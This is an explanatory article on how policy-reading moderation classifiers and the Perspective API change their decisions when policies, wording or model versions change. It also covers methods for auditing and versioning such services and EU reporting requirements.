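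When Li and colleagues removed every rule, all three models passed almost everything and their F1 fell below 6. DynaGuard-8B therefore responds to whether a policy is present. It may have learned to look for anything resembling a violation whenever it sees a list of rules, without checking what the rules are.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialized training eroded the model's ability to reason about policies. This is plausible, but DynaGuard-8B started from Qwen3-8B, a larger model than the one they compared it with. Testing Qwen3-8B itself would have shown more directly what the training changed.

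LPG has to name the violated rule whenever it flags something. Its developers tested it on a version of the DynaGuard test in which they had shuffled many of the rule lists and deleted the violated rules from some items. On this altered test, LPG was 72.2% accurate and DynaGuard-8B 71.8%, a difference of two conversations out of 543. The smaller DynaGuard-4B fell from 71.8% on the original test to 59.5% on the altered one, while LPG fell by less than two points. Naming the rule may help, but there is little evidence that it solves the problem.

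### The same content under different rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, a test for images. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and the majority decided each fact. Fixed rules then determined the correct answer under each policy. A policy for medical education might allow a nude image that a policy for a family app would block.

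The test has 2,000 questions about 265 images, using 28 policies. For 262 of the images, the correct answer is "pass" under some policies and "block" under others. The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of questions with opposite answers about the same image and type of risk. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25.

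| Model | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever changes its answer correctly when the policy changes. F1 is a poor measure here because about half of the correct answers are "block", so a model that blocked every image would score about 67.

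All six existing specialized classifiers in the study had a Policy Shift Score below 11, much worse than guessing, so they must usually have given the same answer under both policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of them to cope with changing policies, and it scored 4.0. Llama Guard 4 also does badly with text. In Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026), it scores 0.045 for following supplied criteria, compared with 0.766 for the company's own CoPE-B-S1 and 0.777 for GPT-5.4. Zentropi wrote that benchmark, so its own model's score deserves some caution.

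Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of policies that require opposite answers for the same image. The training loss includes this term:

**pair loss = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))**

Here s₁ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that forbids the image, and s₂ is its score under the policy that allows it. The loss reaches zero only when s₁ exceeds s₂ by at least m. Because the image is the same in both cases, the model can create that gap only by using the policy. Without this term, average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. DynaGuard apparently wasn't trained on such pairs, which might explain why deleting a rule affected it so little.

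Half of the PolicyShiftBench questions used the same family of policies that PolicyShiftGuard was trained on, which gave that model an advantage. On the other half, with unfamiliar policies, Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard-7B (78.3% against 69.9%) but had a lower Policy Shift Score (55.9 against 70.4). A company with unusual rules should therefore test a general model too.

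Written reasoning helped the general models, as it had in the rule-removal test. It raised the score of one Qwen3.5 model from 18.6 to 29.8 but increased the time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (September 2026) asked a similar question about text. They gave four general language models one of three criteria at a time: whether a text contains offensive language, whether its author has harmful intent, or whether it gives usable instructions for causing harm. Someone who asks how to kill a person and get away with it shows harmful intent but gives no instructions. Llama 3.1 70B flagged that question under both the intent and the instructions criteria.

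The models did worst on items where the intent criterion and the instructions criterion required different answers. They got both answers right in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the best model got both right in 17% of cases. The models were better at separating offensive language from harmful intent, and GPT-5.2 got both answers right in 41% to 78% of those cases.

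Some of these apparent failures probably come from faulty labels. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as whether it describes a method, and fixed formulas turned the scores into labels. Zhang and colleagues had five people check 200 texts. The majority agreed with 84% of the labels for intent and 98% of those for instructions. Errors at those rates would lower the results somewhat, but they can't explain a score of 6%.

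### Changes in wording and order

An edit can also change decisions it was not meant to affect. Lu and colleagues warn that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter a language model's decisions about the same content. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest with the original instruction, 49% with a reworded one, and 33% with the original wording but the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped. Qwen2.5-7B's false-positive rate changed much less, from 21% to 24% after the rewording. These are small, older models, and the difference between them suggests that a company should test the model it plans to use.

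The order of the rules matters too. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules on another dataset, DynaGuard-8B's average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy of about 77%, but its verdicts were only 89% consistent, so it must have corrected some mistakes and made new ones. A company that inserts a new rule at the top of its policy moves every other rule down and may change unrelated decisions.

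DynaGuard-8B was thus too insensitive to the deletion of a rule and too sensitive to the order of the list.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found that a sensible policy edit could also affect posts it wasn't meant to cover. They tested models on 300 posts containing slurs, some of which members of the targeted groups use with pride or affection. To the policy for ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, they added a statement that such reclaimed uses were not violations. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma's F1 for recognizing reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, partly because the statement had made it more lenient in general, somewhat as a higher threshold would.

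A classifier's sensitivity to the policy text is useful when the new text is better. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that researches a subject on the web and drafts a detailed policy. With these policies, the average F1 of an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.752 to 0.792.

A model's explanation is weak evidence that it followed the policy. When Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt, the models used the words of those definitions to justify opposite decisions. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy it received.

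### Ignoring the text or overreacting to it

In an invented example, the football site adds the sentence "Treat obvious exaggeration as harmless" to its policy. It tests two models on 200 borderline comments that both blocked under the old text. Under the new text, the models should allow 40 of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended changes made | 6 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Other decisions changed | 1 of 160 | 20 of 160 |

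The site can't correct Model A by editing the policy. It would have to retrain or replace the model, so it has lost the main advantage of this kind of classifier. Model A looks very stable, and nobody would notice a problem if the site never changed its policy.

Model B makes most of the intended changes but also many unintended ones. If the site received 10,000 borderline comments a month like those in the test, including 500 joking threats, Model B would make 450 intended changes and about 1,190 unintended ones. A careless edit would be worse because it could move the boundary without making any intended changes.

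To detect both problems, a company needs two sets of policy edits. The first set deletes violated rules or adds exemptions, which should change the decisions on particular items. The second rewords rules, reorders the list or corrects typos, which should change almost no decisions, apart from random variation between runs. Using only the first set would favor Model B, and using only the second would favor Model A. The tests require no retraining, and the site can run them on its reference set.

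### Versioning the prompt and the model together

The boundary of a policy-reading classifier depends on both the policy text and the model that reads it. Berlin and Swanda argue that when a definition is short, each model fills the gaps from its own training. Switching models can therefore move a company's boundary even if the policy text stays the same.

Suppose the football site revises its policy and upgrades its model in the same week. It runs all four combinations on 500 reference comments and counts how many each one blocks:

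| | Old policy text | New policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 250 | 230 |
| New model | 262 | 215 |

Changing only the text reduces the number of blocked comments by 20, and changing only the model increases it by 12. If these effects added up, changing both would result in 242 blocked comments, but the actual number is 215. The new text has a larger effect with the new model than with the old one, which the site could not have learned by testing each change separately.

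The site should therefore give each combination its own version number and test it as a unit. The record needs to include:

- the full policy text, with the rules in order
- the instruction around it and the format of the answer
- the exact model version and its settings, such as how much reasoning it may do
- the threshold, if the model returns a score

A developer who uses someone else's policy text should also keep a copy of the version used, because the publisher could revise it later. For example, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which the company could change.

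A company that uses a hosted model may not be able to record everything that affects its classifications. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a model may apply a company's moderation rules only where they fit with instructions from earlier layers of the prompt. If the vendor writes those instructions, it can change them without the company knowing. With a downloadable model such as gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE-B-S1, the company can store the whole system and rerun old versions.

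A bad edit to the policy is easy to reverse, because restoring the old text and model brings back the old decisions, apart from random variation. But anyone who can edit the live policy can change within seconds what the whole site blocks. Even a small correction to the wording should therefore go through the same approval as a change of policy, with a list of the decisions it is expected to affect.

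## The Perspective API and its unannounced updates

When a vendor retrains a hosted classifier, the line between harmful and acceptable text can move for every site and researcher that relies on it. The best-documented case is the Perspective API, Jigsaw's free service for scoring toxicity. Researchers scored the same texts with it in 2020 and 2023, and about one in ten switched between toxic and non-toxic.

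### What Perspective measures

A website sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a toxicity score from 0 to 1. It can also request scores for narrower attributes, such as severe toxicity, insult and threat. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) used interviews and the service's documentation and code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built it. The project grew out of a meeting with women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had tried to silence. This helps explain why Jigsaw defined toxicity by whether a comment drives people out of a discussion.

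The training labels came from crowd workers. At least ten people rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. They were told to count rudeness alone as toxic, which made the labels broader than Jigsaw's public definition.

A Perspective score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, not how toxic the comment is. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalized the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic. If a score of 0.70 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that set, it means about a 2% chance on a site where 1% of comments are toxic.

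At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers tested it as a classifier in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter training data in 29. The other 18 were critiques.

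Jigsaw told developers that it updated its models regularly but warned that it could not announce every update. Users could not choose to keep an older version. Early models had version numbers, and the latest one Rieder and Skop could find in 2021 was the sixth toxicity model, from August 2018.

### The same texts in 2020 and 2023

RealToxicityPrompts is a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, released in 2020. Its creators split each sentence into a prompt and its original continuation, and scored both halves with Perspective before September 2020. Researchers give the prompts to a language model to complete. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored both halves in February 2023, counting a prompt as toxic if its score was above 0.5.

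| | Before September 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The paper describes this as a 49% drop in toxic prompts, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the counts give 46%. Because 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, about 10,300 must have gone the other way for the total to fall by 10,068. Altogether, 10.6% of the prompts changed label.

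The drop probably exaggerates how much more lenient Perspective became on ordinary text, because RealToxicityPrompts selected its sentences by their scores from the old version. It took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, although high-scoring sentences are rare on the web. This sample therefore includes many of the sentences that the old version wrongly scored as toxic, and almost any later version would give those lower scores. It includes few of the toxic sentences that the old version missed, because those are scattered among a huge number of harmless ones.

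But selection can't explain the whole drop. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored text written by language models, which nobody had picked for its high scores. One set came from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. The highest toxicity score among 25 outputs for each prompt, averaged across prompts, was 33.2% in the UDDIA paper and 23.6% when rescored a few months later. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the difference.

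### Why a new scale can't explain the flips

The simplest explanation would be that Jigsaw changed the scale, for instance by normalizing the scores on a different set of comments. Every score might then fall while the texts stayed in the same order, from least to most toxic. Users could restore their old decisions by lowering their thresholds.

The 232 prompts that became toxic rule this out. Suppose the new score is g(old score), where g is any formula that gives higher new scores to texts with higher old scores. Take a prompt A that went from toxic to non-toxic, and a prompt B that went the other way:

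1. In 2020, A scored above 0.5 and B did not, so A's score was higher.
2. Because g preserves the order, A's score must also be higher in 2023.
3. But in 2023, B scored above 0.5 and A did not, so B's score was higher.

The second and third steps contradict each other, so no such formula can produce flips in both directions, whether g lowers scores, raises them, or does both on different parts of the scale. One pair of prompts would be enough to prove this, and the dataset contains about 2.4 million pairs (232 × 10,300).

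Some of the changes were enormous:

| Beginning of the sentence | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| "Are you developing an IoT product" | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| "They have made assloads of animated shorts" | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| "The reason we're such consummate bullshitters is" | 0.10 | 0.78 |

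A website that hid comments scoring above 0.5 could not have gone back to hiding the same comments by changing its threshold. To hide the sentence about the football club again, it would have needed a threshold of 0.01, which would have hidden almost everything else too.

The flips prove that the order changed, but not by how much. A general lowering of scores may still account for most of the drop. Comparing the prompts' ranks in 2020 and 2023 would show how much the order changed, including among texts that never crossed 0.5.

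### Corrected mistakes or a different idea of toxicity

The largest changes look like corrections. A sentence about arthropods would not make anyone leave a discussion. Among the prompts that became toxic, the ten whose scores rose most all contain obscenities in compound or altered forms, such as "assloads". Rieder and Skop report that Perspective used embeddings of whole words. A model of that kind can easily miss an obscenity outside its vocabulary. In early 2022, Google researchers described a new model for Perspective that processes text in units smaller than words, so it could recognize the obscene part of a longer word. The changes are consistent with a switch to that model, though Jigsaw did not say which version was running in February 2023.

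But ten extreme cases are weak evidence about the other flips. Among the prompts that stopped being toxic, Pozzobon and colleagues noticed many containing "black", "white" or "sex". These changes could also be corrections. Soon after the launch in 2017, researchers and activists found that Perspective gave high scores to harmless comments with words like "black" or "gay". Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as non-toxic examples. More work of this kind would lower the scores of many harmless prompts.

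A decision to tolerate more sexual language or more hostile remarks about race would lower the scores of prompts with the same words. An outsider would need the labels and instructions behind each version to tell the two explanations apart. Rieder and Skop found that Jigsaw had never fully explained what was in its main training set and no longer published details of recent updates. Researchers could pay people to relabel a sample of the flipped prompts. This would show which version agrees better with readers today, but not whether Jigsaw had changed what it asked its labelers to mark.

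A second test raises the same problem. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, ran an experiment on reducing toxic output from GPT-2 before and after a Perspective update, with the same prompts and settings. These are the shares of outputs that Perspective marked with each attribute:

| Attribute | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 39.5% | 39.4% |
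| Severe toxicity | 36.5% | 5.1% |
| Profanity | 41.2% | 31.4% |
| Threat | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| Identity attack | 12.5% | 2.8% |

Before the update, Perspective marked almost as many outputs "severely toxic" as "toxic", so the severe category barely separated the worst outputs from other toxic ones. The new figure is more plausible, and Jigsaw may have been fixing a fault, but it may also have raised its standard for what counts as severe. These figures don't show that Perspective ranked the texts differently after the update, because a new scale for severe toxicity could produce the same drop.

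### The case for updating

Freezing the 2018 model would have been a bad way to keep the definition of harm stable. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A newspaper that used those scores to sort its comments would have kept holding back comments from readers who mentioned being gay. The model would also have missed new slurs and deliberate misspellings. For a moderation team, an update that fixes such mistakes is worth having even if old scores can no longer be compared with new ones.

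Researchers comparing results from different years need the opposite. Jigsaw could have served both groups by keeping old versions available for a while and announcing each new one. Google does much of this for Model Armor, another of its safety filters. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* gives each version's number, release date and improvements, and customers can choose which version they use. Running several versions costs money, and Perspective was free. But with even a dated notice, users would have known when to check their thresholds and rescore their data.

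### Changed rankings

HELM, a benchmark for language models, used Perspective to measure how often each model completed a prompt with toxic text. HELM is a "living" benchmark, so its maintainers keep adding models. They scored each model's outputs when they added the model and did not update the results, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective.

Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 HELM models in April 2023, about six months after HELM's release. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed position in the ranking, which runs from least to most toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but fell from 31st to 34th as other models overtook it.

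A change of 1.7 percentage points moved a model 12 places because many models had almost the same share. Anyone choosing between them by rank was already relying on tiny differences. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a developer looking for one would probably have made the same choice.

HELM also reported results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, which it sorted by their 2020 scores. Many of its "toxic" prompts therefore no longer scored as toxic on Perspective, and these prompts provoke fewer toxic outputs. When Pozzobon and colleagues sorted the prompts by their new scores, the share of toxic outputs from one Aleph Alpha model rose from 8.5% to 11.7%. The common practice of rescoring only the outputs can thus make a model look safer than it is.

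Old scores can also make a new method look better than other methods. The UDDIA paper compared its results with other methods' scores taken from an earlier paper. If Perspective had become more lenient in the meantime, the newer method had an unfair advantage. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored every method's outputs with the same version of Perspective, UDDIA did worse relative to the others than in the published comparison.

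### A control set for living benchmarks

Pozzobon and colleagues propose that a living benchmark keep a control set, which serves as a reference set for the scoring service. Its maintainers would follow these steps whenever they add a model:

1. Rescore the control set with the current version of Perspective.
2. If the results have changed, rescore the outputs of every earlier model.
3. If they can't rescore a model, mark its result as outdated or remove it.

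This takes little work, because the maintainers rescore the whole benchmark only when something has changed. But they should check each attribute separately. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, the share of toxic outputs changed by only 0.1 points while the share of severely toxic ones fell by 31.4 points, so a check on overall toxicity would have missed the update.

The second step also requires the original outputs, so Pozzobon and colleagues could study only work whose authors had published or shared them. They therefore advise researchers to release their outputs along with the scores and the date of scoring.

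### The closure and the score archive

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, after which no one will be able to rescore anything with it. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It will not help users move to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues built an archive of Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and HateCheck. They collected the scores between May 22 and August 28, 2026. To respect the datasets' licenses and access restrictions, they published an identifier for each text instead of the text itself. Users have to get the originals elsewhere, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

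The archive preserves one stage of Perspective's history well. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its boundary differs from Perspective's in 2026. They can also study Perspective's biases after the service shuts down. For RealToxicityPrompts, they can compare the 2026 scores with those from 2020 and 2023 to see whether the prompts whose classification changed have kept the new one.

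Archived scores can't replace the classifier, because they cover only existing texts. If a researcher measured the toxicity of a forum with Perspective in 2024 and wanted to repeat the study in 2028, the archive wouldn't include the new comments. The researcher could train a model to imitate the archived scores, but would then have trouble telling a change in the forum from a flaw in the imitation. It would be better to score the comments from both years with one new classifier, provided the researcher had kept the 2024 comments.

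The archive also can't recover the versions that produced earlier results. A paper from 2021 may have used a version whose scores nobody saved, and the 2026 scores can't show whether the paper's results were correct at the time.

Even the archived scores may not all come from one version. Perspective's version number isn't available, so Hartmann and colleagues recorded the time of each request. If Jigsaw updated the model in July 2026, some datasets have scores from before the update and others from after it. A partial check is possible because the archive includes two German-language datasets twice, from separate public releases that Hartmann and colleagues scored independently. If they scored the two copies of a dataset on different dates, differences between the scores could reveal an update.

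### Requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a tool to replace Perspective in research. Two of them address the problems that made its changes so hard to interpret:

- **Reproducibility:** every result should record the model, dataset and metric behind it, and each release should have a fixed version that researchers can cite.
- **Validity:** the tool's documentation should state what it measures, under what conditions, and where that definition stops applying.

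Version numbers would have let Pozzobon and colleagues link each change in the scores to a particular release. To tell whether Jigsaw had corrected mistakes or changed its idea of toxicity, they would also have needed a record of each version's definition and labeling instructions.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets both requirements. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, uses a model name that always points to the latest version. Detoxify, a popular open-source alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so inherits Jigsaw's vague idea of toxicity. Classifiers that take a written policy as input let users write their own definition, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that people seldom track their prompt versions carefully.

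A fixed version also has to remain available after the company stops running it. Even if Jigsaw had numbered every release and kept them all online, researchers would still lose access to them on December 31. Hartmann and colleagues therefore recommend that new projects use clearly versioned models whose weights anyone can download. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its old models and labeling guidelines. Outsiders could then rerun the 2020 and 2023 versions on the same prompts and check whether the labelers' instructions changed between those versions.

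## Audits and public reporting of deployed classifiers

Outsiders rarely see a classifier's training data, labeling guidelines or old versions. If the company offers the classifier as a service, outsiders can send it test items and record the decisions. Otherwise they depend on the figures the company publishes.

### Testing a live service

An auditor needs only a set of labeled texts and an account with the service. The auditor compares the service's answers with the labels to find its error rates, then compares those rates across different kinds of text to see roughly where the service's boundary between harmful and harmless text lies.

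*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used this method on five commercial services, sending them over five million queries drawn from four datasets. The table covers two of the datasets, Civil Comments and SBIC. Civil Comments consists of reader comments in which the abuse is mostly explicit, while SBIC focuses on implied hate and stereotypes.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
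|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

A website that replaced Google's service with Perspective would block far fewer harmless comments and miss far more hateful ones, even if its own rules stayed the same. Perspective's low false-positive rate on Civil Comments may understate how often it flags harmless comments elsewhere, because Jigsaw published that dataset and may have trained Perspective on similar comments.

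These error rates also depend on the threshold. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implicit hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones. Yet its ROC-AUC was 82.9%, so it usually gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. An auditor can't tell what a website blocks without knowing its threshold.

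Hartmann and colleagues also replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities and compared the scores. Words for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The swap shouldn't change the score of a neutral sentence, so nobody has to decide which texts are hateful. This makes the test useful for repeated audits.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on hate speech about 125 groups. The systems included the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective, and general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching describes "dramatic inconsistencies" in how the systems classified identical content. Fasching and Lelkes attribute the disagreements to systematic differences in the systems' boundaries for hate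 speech. A company that changes vendors is therefore likely to change its definition of harm too.

### Repeating an audit

A single audit can't show drift. A service that misses 25% of hateful comments today may have missed 10% or 40% last year. Someone else's older audit is little help if it used different texts, labels or thresholds. But an auditor who has saved the texts and the raw scores can use them as a reference set.

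Hartmann and colleagues ran their first two experiments in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July, with consistent results. This is some evidence that the services were stable, but the runs were only three months apart, and error rates can stay similar when changes in individual decisions offset each other. They call their findings "a snapshot in time" and recommend comparing versions over longer periods. Rescoring 50,000 comments takes only about 14 hours, even at Perspective's limit of one query per second.

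Few studies have sent identical texts to successive versions of a moderation system. The clearest case is the rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective. For refusals, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Chen, Zaharia and Zou is the best-known comparison. It put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. The test measured the models' own refusals, not those of a separate refusal classifier.

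Frequent checks can also show when a service changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored language models at 189 access points, or endpoints, run by ten providers:

1. Every hour, they sent each model the single letter "x" and asked for one token, a word or part of a word.
2. They recorded the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next even when nothing has changed.
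3. They compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24.
4. They reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of about one per monitored endpoint every 14 months. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two providers replied to questions about suspected changes but would not give details, so the researchers could not confirm what had happened.

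These were general language models, and the rate may be quite different for moderation services. The method should still be easy to apply to them, because many already return numerical scores. An outsider could score a few fixed texts every day for almost nothing. An alarm would not show whether the service had become stricter, or even whether the model had changed, since new hardware can also shift the scores. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using such alarms to decide when to run a fuller audit.

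Some services return only a decision. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a language model from its output text alone. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts on which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the mix of answers, and monitors the answers to them. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only output text. For a moderation service, the equivalent inputs would be comments that score very close to the threshold.

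### Audits with few queries

Full audits can be expensive, because some vendors charge for each request. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, tried to reduce the number of queries needed to find out whether a classifier works worse for one group than for another. They measure:

**gap = ROC-AUC for group A − ROC-AUC for group B**

Their method, BAFA, works in four steps:

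1. Send a small sample of labeled comments about both groups and record the scores.
2. Train two small models that roughly reproduce those scores, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest.
3. Send the comments on which the two models disagree most.
4. Repeat until the largest and smallest gaps are close together, then report the midpoint.

On Civil Comments, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. At a tolerance of 0.05, BAFA needed 80 and ordinary sampling needed 452.

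The researchers had deliberately biased the target classifier, giving it a gap of about 0.14, so BAFA might not reduce queries as much on a live moderation service. When they tested GPT-4.1-mini on guessing people's occupations from biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The method reduces only the number of queries, so the auditor still needs correct labels for the whole pool of comments, about 50,000 in this case, and enough computing power to keep retraining the two models.

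BAFA would also miss some important kinds of drift. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update halved every score, a website with a fixed threshold would block much less while the gap stayed the same. BAFA also chooses its comments during the audit, so two audits may use different ones. An auditor looking for drift should resend all the comments from the first audit before letting BAFA choose new ones.

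Hartmann and colleagues recommend repeating audits after model updates, policy changes and changes in language. Audits that need fewer queries are easier to repeat, but the auditor still has to know when an update happened.

### The meaning of "latest"

Every example in OpenAI's moderation guide uses the model name "omni-moderation-latest", which refers to whatever version OpenAI is currently running. The guide gives no date or version number for it, and the sample response contains the same name. A developer who saved only such responses could not tell later which version had made a decision.

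OpenAI's warning about recalibration applies to rules based on scores. An upgrade could presumably also change the service's yes-or-no flag, and developers who rely on the flag have no threshold to adjust. Developers who use scores need the old scores to recalibrate, and must have saved them before the upgrade because "latest" will no longer give them the previous model.

How a vendor names its versions determines what a second audit can establish:

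| Vendor's practice | What a second audit can establish |
|---|---|
| Old versions stay available under fixed names | Which decisions differ between any two versions, even if nobody saved the old scores |
| One changing name, with dated notices of updates | Which decisions changed since the last saved scores, and which updates could be responsible |
| One changing name, without notices | Which decisions changed between two audits, but not when or how often the model changed |

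Google's Model Armor comes closest to the first practice. In their 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not adequately document their models and version updates. Anyone who repeats the audit can compare the new results with those from 2024, but can't match the 2024 results to a numbered version.

Chauvin and colleagues point out that users normally can't verify that a vendor keeps serving the same model under a fixed name. An auditor should therefore rescore a few old texts even if the version number hasn't changed.

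### What EU law requires

Outsiders can't test Facebook's classifiers in the same way, because Meta doesn't offer them as a public service. Outsiders studying large social networks have to rely more on published figures, some of which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires.

Article 15 of the DSA requires online services, except small ones, to publish reports on their moderation at least once a year. If a service moderates automatically, the report has to describe the purpose of the automation and include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language (Article 42). They must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year (Article 37).

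Unlike the audits by Hartmann and colleagues, these audits check whether a platform has met its legal obligations. Article 37 does not require the auditor to run the same posts through successive versions of a classifier, so a platform could pass every year even if its classifier's boundary between harmful and acceptable posts moved.

Under Article 40(4), approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this did not cover Perspective. Google had to provide such access for its largest services, but Jigsaw did not.

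### Error rates from different years

Article 15 gives no formula for the "rate of error", and the reported rate depends heavily on which formula is used. In an invented example, the football site receives 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 1,000 comments, including 100 harmless ones, and the site restores 30 of those after appeals.

| Possible error rate | Calculation | Result |
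|---|---|---|
| Blocks reversed on appeal | 30 ÷ 1,000 | 3% |
| Blocks that were wrong | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| Harmless comments blocked | 100 ÷ 98,000 | 0.1% |
| Harmful comments missed | 1,100 ÷ 2,000 | 55% |
| All decisions that were wrong | 1,200 ÷ 100,000 | 1.2% |

All five figures describe the same classifier. The first figure is particularly risky to compare over time because it falls if appealing becomes harder. The precision that Meta publishes is 100% minus the second figure.

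Standard formulas would solve only part of the problem, because a company judges mistakes by its current policy. After Meta loosened its hateful conduct rules in January 2025, removing certain posts that the old rules prohibited became a mistake. The error rates for 2024 and 2026 are both correct, but they measure errors against different rules.

Suppose the football site exempts joking threats in 2025. In both 2024 and 2026, it blocks 1,000 comments and finds that 100 of the blocks were mistakes under the policy in force. The blocks in 2024 included 150 joking threats that were harmful under the old policy. In 2026, 40 of the 100 mistakes are joking threats that the classifier should have stopped blocking. The site can judge both sets of blocks under both policies:

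| | Mistakes under the 2024 policy | Mistakes under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Comments blocked in 2024 | 10% | 25% |
| Comments blocked in 2026 | 6% | 10% |

The site's public reports would give 10% for both years, as if nothing had changed. But its blocks became more accurate under either policy, and it stopped blocking most joking threats. To publish the full table, the site has to keep a random sample of its old decisions and have reviewers judge them again.

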